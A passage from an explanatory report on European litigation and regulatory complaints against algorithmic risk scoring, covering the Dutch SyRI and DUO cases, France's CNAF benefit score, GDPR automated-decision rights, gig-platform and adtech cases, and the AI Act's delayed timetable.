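Other profiling continued after the SyRI judgment. Rotterdam, whose mayor had stopped SyRI in 2019, used its own model to score welfare recipients until 2021. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile until 2023 to decide which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. Students scored higher if they were younger, were in vocational education or lived near their parents. The profile did not include ethnic origin, but students with a migration background were much more likely to be checked. Journalists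 exposed the pattern more than three years after the judgment. The government apologised in 2024 and promised to repay about EUR 61 million to more than 10,000 current and former students.

DUO's case suggests that the SyRI precedent did not lead agencies to examine their own systems closely. DUO's profile was far simpler than SyRI, with a handful of criteria and no vast pool of linked data. The SyRI ruling was based on the amount of data and the secrecy of the model, so DUO had little reason to think that it had a problem.

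Parliament has also passed a new data-sharing law, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which has been in force since 1 March 2025. Critics nicknamed the bill "Super SyRI". In *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021) called the legislation the government proposed after the judgment arguably more invasive than SyRI.

The act is quite different in scope, though. Under the SyRI law, agencies could form a new alliance for each project and look for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. The new act covers four existing partnerships, which Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) lists:

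- Care and Safety Houses, which handle cases that cut across crime, care and municipal services, such as domestic violence.
- Regional Information and Expertise Centres, which fight organised crime.
- The Financial Expertise Centre, which tries to reduce illicit money flows.
- iCOV, which traces hidden assets that may come from crime or tax evasion.

An ordinary benefit claimant is a less obvious target under the act than under SyRI, but some of the information may be more sensitive. SyRI could use health insurance data only to see whether someone was insured, whereas Care and Safety Houses deal with people in severe mental confusion. The government says that the act sets strict conditions and safeguards. Future litigants can use the SyRI judgment to test this by asking whether someone outside a partnership can check how it selects people.

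The Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism has gone further than the court and called for a halt to data-driven profiling. The best reply is that agencies can't check everybody, so without profiles they would still have to choose whom to check. Inspectors' instincts may be just as biased, and they can't be examined the way code can. Choosing people at random is fairer, but it would probably mean more checks on people who have done nothing wrong.

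This defence depends on the profile finding clearly more errors than a random draw would. An agency can measure that by checking a random sample alongside the people its profile selects. The Hague court did not ask for such evidence, but a future court reasonably could.

### A withdrawal in Britain and a disclosure in Poland

Another case in DFF's records concerned a "streaming tool" that the UK Home Office used from 2015 to rate visa applications green, amber or red, partly according to the applicant's nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool with Foxglove, a legal non-profit. They argued that it was discriminatory and that past refusals counted against a nationality, which led to more refusals. In August 2020, before any judge had ruled, the Home Office said it would drop the tool and redesign the process, but it did not accept the allegations.

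Applicants benefited sooner than they would have from a trial, and the claimants avoided the risk of losing. But no court ruled on whether sorting people by nationality in this way was lawful. The Home Office could design a replacement without a judgment to constrain it, and claimants against other systems had no ruling to cite.

In Poland, the Moje Państwo Foundation went to court to find out how the justice ministry's software assigns cases to judges at random. The ministry had refused to explain, saying the algorithm was technical rather than public information. The information mattered because anyone able to steer the draw could choose the judge in a politically sensitive case.

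The foundation got the kind of disclosure that the Hague court refused, but the ruling left the software in use. Publishing the algorithm also doesn't prove that officials follow it, so someone still has to compare it with the cases that judges actually receive. Seeking disclosure was nonetheless a sensible first step, because a claimant who can see a system no longer has to rely on a court holding secrecy against the government.

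### The French benefit score

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, runs a much larger risk-scoring system than SyRI. Every month it calculates more than 13 million scores from data on over 32 million people, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). Inspectors then work from lists sorted with the highest scores first.

In 2021 the scores led to about 254,000 checks, affecting roughly 1.9% of households receiving benefits. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief for the claimants, cites minutes of CNAF's own AI ethics committee, which record that inspectors check nearly all households in the top 1% of scores.

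According to Digital Freedom Fund's *Discriminatory welfare risk-scoring algorithm*, DFF gave La Quadrature du Net EUR 20,303 for research and then EUR 30,880 for the lawsuit. The research used older versions of the algorithm because CNAF would not release the current one. When La Quadrature and 14 other organisations asked CNAF to abandon the score, it did not answer, which French law treats as a refusal. In October 2024 they challenged the refusal before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court (case no. 498440). Ten more organisations joined in January 2026, including trade unions, a single mothers' group and Panoptykon from Poland.

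On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the source code of a new model it had begun using that month. The model calculates one score for months in which CNAF filled in a household's income automatically and another for months in which it did not, then combines them. Some of the variables the claimants object to are below, along with one that lowers the score.

| Feature of the household | Odds ratio, income not pre-filled | Odds ratio, income pre-filled |
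|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit above EUR 250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Total benefits above EUR 1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Total benefits of EUR 200–1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| A child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Two or more changes in entitlement to minimum income benefit in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| A partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An odds ratio above 1 raises the score. Suppose a household's other features give it a predicted risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 2.6 changes the odds to 2.6 to 9, which is a risk of about 22%. The ratios multiply, so having a child over 19, EUR 300 of in-work benefit and EUR 1,000 of benefits in total would multiply the household's odds by 2.6 × 1.8 × 2.1, or nearly 10. Its predicted risk would rise from 10% to about 52%, although none of these features is evidence of dishonesty.

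The claimants say that the score discriminates directly because it uses variables such as family situation and poverty, and French law forbids treating people unfavourably on those grounds. CNAF replies that it needs this information to work out what each household is owed. The claimants answer, quite convincingly, that using a child's age to calculate a benefit harms nobody, but using it to decide whom to investigate might.

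The claimants also allege indirect discrimination, relying mainly on an internal CNAF study from October 2025. It compared recipients with the top 5% of scores to all recipients, and found that single mothers, unemployed people and non-EU nationals were among those over-represented in the top group. According to the claimants' brief, CNAF now says the study is not reliable or significant. That position is awkward because CNAF's statisticians looked at all recipients rather than a sample.

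CNAF's stronger argument is that any method of selection burdens some groups more than others. It accepts that its model tends to target low-income households more than better-off ones, but says that the model is less likely to target households with no income, and that random checks would shift the burden onto other groups. CNAF (2026) also presents the model as a way to reduce both overpayments and arrears, so some of the people it flags may be owed money.

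People with irregular incomes and several benefits may well have more errors in their files, so over-representation alone doesn't settle the matter. But CNAF would need to show that the score finds those errors well enough to justify the burden on the people it singles out. The claimants dispute that it does, citing CNAF's own statistics. The Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsman, took their side in an opinion to the court in October 2025 (DFF's page says 2024). The opinion carries weight but does not bind the judges.

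Publishing the code has made the case harder to win on the grounds that succeeded in the Dutch case. Secrecy was decisive there, and CNAF can now say that anyone may inspect its model. The French judges may therefore have to address the questions about discrimination and automated decisions that the Dutch judges avoided. A victory on those grounds would be more useful to claimants elsewhere, because a government could not avoid it by publishing its code.

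The new model also creates a procedural problem. The lawsuit challenges CNAF's 2024 refusal to stop using an algorithm that it has since replaced, and the claimants still had not seen the old version when they filed their brief at the end of January 2026. They therefore added a fallback request, asking the court to strike down the score from January 2026 onwards if it upholds the original refusal. Without such a request, an agency could escape judgment by updating its software whenever a case neared its end.

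The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. They expected a hearing in spring 2026. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a ruling or referral.

A ban on the score would not stop CNAF from selecting people for checks in other ways. CNAF (2026) says its local offices also pick files because of inconsistencies in the data or tip-offs from partner bodies. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), some of those tip-offs come from the police, who prompt several thousand checks a year without having to give reasons. In November 2026 the group began a separate lawsuit against the rules that let the police and benefit agencies exchange this information.

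## Lawsuits compared with enforcement under the GDPR and the AI Act

The groups that fought SyRI and the French benefit score went to court, but the GDPR also lets people complain to a data protection authority. Complaining is free, doesn't require a lawyer and can lead to a large fine. DFF pays for both kinds of action, so its grantees' cases against companies are a fairly good way to compare the two.

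### What people can demand under the GDPR

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If it makes automated decisions about them, it must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the loss of a job or the refusal of a loan. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

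The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a company could have an employee approve whatever the software suggests. In 2021 the Portuguese authority refused to accept such token involvement in a case about software that monitors students during exams. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Legal Pathways for Platform Accountability in Europe*, a May 2025 guide for litigators, cites the decision as part of a wider trend of authorities and courts asking whether the human has any real influence.

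People who think an organisation has broken the GDPR can complain to a data protection authority under Article 77, sue the organisation under Article 79, or do both. The authority must handle the complaint, and Article 78 lets people sue the authority if it doesn't. Under Article 80, they can ask a non-profit to do all this for them, which helps workers who fear retaliation.

Two judgments of the Court of Justice have made these rights much more useful. In SCHUFA (2023), the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a woman in Germany who was refused a loan after the country's largest credit bureau gave her a poor score. The bureau argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. Lenders generally don't know how the bureau calculates its scores, so if the court had agreed, nobody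 would have had to explain the result to her.

The same reasoning could apply to the scores that employers and welfare agencies use. An agency can still reply that its inspectors reach their own conclusions, so the argument is likely to shift to how often the inspectors disagree with the score.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing EUR 10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the credit firm had used their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might help to say how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person can see.

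### Uber and Ola in court

Worker Info Exchange, founded by former Uber driver James Farrar, helps gig workers get their data from platforms. Research funded by a 2021 DFF grant informed several of its cases against Uber and Ola Cabs, another ride-hailing company.

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court refused much of what the drivers asked for, and accepted that Uber's staff had reviewed suspected fraud before closing drivers' accounts. In April 2023 the Court of Appeal largely reversed this, finding that Uber had dismissed drivers, and Ola had docked a driver's pay, without meaningful human involvement. It ordered both companies to give drivers information about the automated decisions that allocate work and set fares, including "dynamic" pay, which varies from job to job.

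Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 the district court ordered it to pay EUR 584,000 in penalties for failing to give dismissed drivers the explanations they were due. Uber has since agreed on a protocol with Worker Info Exchange that makes it much easier to request data, according to the Digital Freedom Fund, and has revised its privacy policy several times.

The appeal was a major victory for access to information, but it did not by itself raise drivers' pay, since they still have to use what they learn to bargain or sue. Farrar, who wrote the DFF guide's chapter on platform work, wonders whether an explanation of a past pay decision helps drivers understand current ones, because the software keeps changing.

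### Complaints about Glovo and online advertising

In 2022 a group now called Reversing.Works complained to the Italian data protection authority about the delivery platform Glovo. The group's research indicated that Glovo was monitoring couriers and retaliating against them. In November 2024 the authority fined Glovo's Italian subsidiary, Foodinho, EUR 5 million and ordered it to change its practices. The violations included automated decisions about who got work, unlawful use of biometric data and tracking outside working hours.

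The authority had already fined Foodinho in 2021 over a scoring system that penalised riders who turned down shifts because they were ill or caring for someone. It fined the company again three years later, which suggests that the first fine did not solve the problem. In 2025 DFF gave Reversing.Works a new grant to challenge a food delivery platform's data practices.

The complaints about online advertising, or "adtech", were more ambitious. When someone opens a web page, an automated auction often decides which advert they see and sends data about them to many potential bidders. The Open Rights Group in the UK, Panoptykon and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe coordinated complaints about these auctions to 21 data protection authorities.

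In the UK, the data protection authority acknowledged widespread illegality but closed the Open Rights Group's complaint. The group asked a tribunal to reopen it and lost in November 2021, though it did get the authority to say that the complaint had been central to the authority's plans for the industry. That statement is evidence of influence, but it doesn't oblige any advertiser to stop illegal practices.

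The Belgian authority went further, ruling in February 2022 against IAB Europe, the trade body behind a widely used system for recording whether people accept tracking. IAB Europe appealed, and the Belgian court sent questions to the Court of Justice. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held that the consent records could be personal data and that IAB Europe could share responsibility for them.

In May 2025 the Brussels court set aside the original decision on procedural grounds but confirmed that IAB Europe had broken the GDPR and kept the EUR 250,000 fine. It did not hold IAB Europe responsible for everything that advertisers later do with the data. The complainants won on an important point about consent, but the ruling did not end the auctions. The Open Rights Group and La Quadrature du Net had already filed separate complaints against LiveRamp, an advertising and data company that they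 consider even more intrusive.

### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR mostly deals with personal data, while the AI Act sets rules for the systems themselves. In *Big Tech Platforms*, the Digital Freedom Fund objected that the draft act created no enforceable rights or concrete means of redress. The final version gives people a right to complain and a right to an explanation, but both are fairly weak.

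In July 2026 the EU also postponed many of the act's duties through the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
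| Right to complain (Article 85) and right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

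The AI Act's prohibitions are the strongest of its provisions already in force. They cover some forms of social scoring, as well as systems that manipulate people or exploit their age, disability or poverty in harmful ways. Fines can reach EUR 35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a complainant who alleges manipulation has to show that the system distorts people's behaviour and is reasonably likely to harm someone, which is hard to prove.

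Most of the systems in DFF's cases are more likely to count as high-risk than prohibited under the AI Act. Their developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of data and make human oversight possible. Under Article 27 of the Act, public bodies will also have to assess how a high-risk system might affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. The Dutch government's failure to assess each SyRI project counted against it in court, so this duty could prevent some lawsuits. However, it won't apply until December 2027, and agencies may have until 2030 to make older systems comply.

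Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of regulator that checks whether products are safe, without having to show that the AI system affected them. However, Laura Lazaro Cabrera, who wrote the DFF guide's chapter on the Act, points out that the authority only has to take the complaint into account. It doesn't have to reply, whereas a data protection authority must investigate and respond.

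Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role that a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. It is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in that it also covers systems that only help a human decide. The right is not on the list of delayed provisions in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so it formally applies now. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so an employer could argue that it owes nobody an explanation before then.

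One change in the omnibus could help with discrimination cases. Organisations that use AI systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This removes one reason an agency might give for not testing its own risk score, although the new rule doesn't require the test.

### Changes to the GDPR and platform work

The GDPR has not changed yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate omnibus that would narrow the definition of personal data and relax Article 22, so that a company could justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

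The member states have resisted some of this. A draft from early 2026 left out the change to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. The position the governments agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed many amendments. The campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of them for its *Ranking* (2026).

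Litigators have particular reason to worry about the Commission's proposal to make it easier to refuse access requests that it considers abusive, including those people make for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber's drivers wanted their data partly to fight dismissals and low pay, so a company could try to use such a rule against them. Turki reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) that a study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded the proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

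The Platform Work Directive strengthens those rights. It came into force in December 2024, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone, that person is presumed to be an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also explain automated decisions about pay, shifts and suspensions, even to self-employed people and even if the software only supports a human's decision.

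Workers in countries that missed the deadline may have to wait for most of these benefits. The directive also leaves open whether platforms must pay people for time spent waiting for a job. Farrar argues that the GDPR already forbids fully automated dynamic pay because no exception in Article 22 covers it, and has fought Uber over this issue for years. Platforms would presumably answer that their contracts require such pay.

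### The case for relying on regulators

A regulator can act before anyone is harmed. Courts usually need a claimant, and the people affected may not know that a system has scored them. Courts also depend heavily on what the two sides choose to show them. In the SyRI case, the judges never saw the risk model. By contrast, a data protection authority can demand documents and inspect systems on its own initiative. Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can demand access to software, buy products under a false identity and take them apart to see how they work.

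Regulators can also build technical knowledge over many cases, which makes them repeat players like the companies they supervise. Someone with a small claim can complain to a regulator for free, while a lawyer would cost many gig workers far more than they could hope to win, as Farrar notes. But a complaint can be expensive to prepare if it depends on months of technical research.

A regulator's decision can affect a whole industry. The Digital Freedom Fund wrote that the Belgian ruling would require more than 1,000 companies, including Google and Amazon, to delete data, but the outcome of the appeal now makes that prediction look optimistic. A judgment of the Court of Justice has a wider effect, but few cases reach that court.

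### DFF's reply

DFF's main argument for litigation is that regulators often don't use their powers. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, who wrote the guide's chapter on the GDPR, says that some authorities take years over complaints or hesitate to punish systemic violations. DFF has an interest in making litigation look necessary, but the adtech complaints support its criticism of regulators.

It is less clear that lawsuits are faster. These are some of the cases that DFF has supported:

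| Case | Route | Start | First decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches of asylum seekers' phones, Germany | Court | May 2020 | June 2021 |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Court | March 2018 | February 2020 |
| Glovo, Italy | Regulator | 2022 | November 2024 |
| Adtech, Belgium | Regulator | 2019 | February 2022 |
| Facebook's removal of a drug charity's pages, Poland | Court | 2018 | March 2024 |
| Benefit score, France | Court | October 2024 | None reported by early December 2026 |

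Courts made both the quickest decision and the slowest. Appeals can add years to either route, as they did in Belgium, and Meta has appealed in the Polish case. The table probably makes regulators look better than they are, since complaints that went nowhere are less likely to appear among DFF's published successes. Litigation is more certain to produce an answer eventually, because a court can't ignore an admissible claim.

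Lawsuits can also push regulators to take complaints seriously, but they can't guarantee a penalty. In a second pair of cases about SCHUFA in 2023, the Court of Justice held that national courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint, not just check that the authority followed the right procedure. In 2024, however, the court held that an authority that finds a violation doesn't always have to impose a fine or other corrective measure.

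Courts may be better protected from political pressure than data protection authorities, which are also independent by law but rely on the state for their budgets. The Digital Freedom Fund's *DFF Annual Report 2024* describes European courts as largely intact and independent while some other forms of democratic oversight fail. That claim is broad, and DFF itself backed the Polish case over the justice ministry's software for assigning judges.

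The AI Act raises sharper concerns about enforcers' independence. Member states can require market surveillance authorities to get permission from a court or another public body before they use their powers. The AI Office, which supervises some of the largest companies' systems, is part of the European Commission and could come under pressure to be lenient with an industry that the Commission wants to help grow.

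### Using the routes together

The two judgments that did most to widen the GDPR both began as complaints to authorities, but neither complaint would have changed EU law without a court. In the first SCHUFA case, the regional authority declined to act against the credit bureau, so the woman who had complained sued the authority, and the German court asked the Court of Justice for its view. In Austria, the authority supported a phone customer, but further court proceedings were needed to establish what the credit firm had to explain.

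Companies can also challenge regulators in court, and campaigners may need to help defend decisions they support. In Norway, the data protection authority fined the dating app Grindr NOK 65 million (about EUR 5.8 million) for sharing sensitive data with other companies. Grindr appealed, and DFF paid for the Norwegian Consumer Council and noyb to intervene. The appeals board upheld the fine in September 2023. The authority might have won without them, but funding the defence of an existing decision is less risky than funding a new case.

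The same evidence can also be used in both lawsuits and regulatory enforcement. The Italian authority took Reversing.Works' research into account when it ruled against Glovo. Drivers can use the GDPR to find out how an app controls their work, then use that information to claim employment rights under the Platform Work Directive. Courts hearing claims under the directive can order platforms to disclose evidence, which should reduce regulators' advantage in obtaining facts.

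Domínguez de Olazábal warns litigators to plan such combinations carefully, because EU law limits how far authorities can punish a company twice for the same conduct. A modest fine from one regulator could make it harder for another to impose a larger one. The risk is smaller when a group asks one body for information and another for a penalty.

Using both laws may be especially useful while so much of the AI Act is on hold. Someone who suspects an employer or agency of using a prohibited system can complain under Article 85 of the AI Act and, if the system uses their personal data, under Article 77 of the GDPR as well. The market surveillance authority may never reply, but the data protection authority has to, and the complainant can take it to court if it doesn't.
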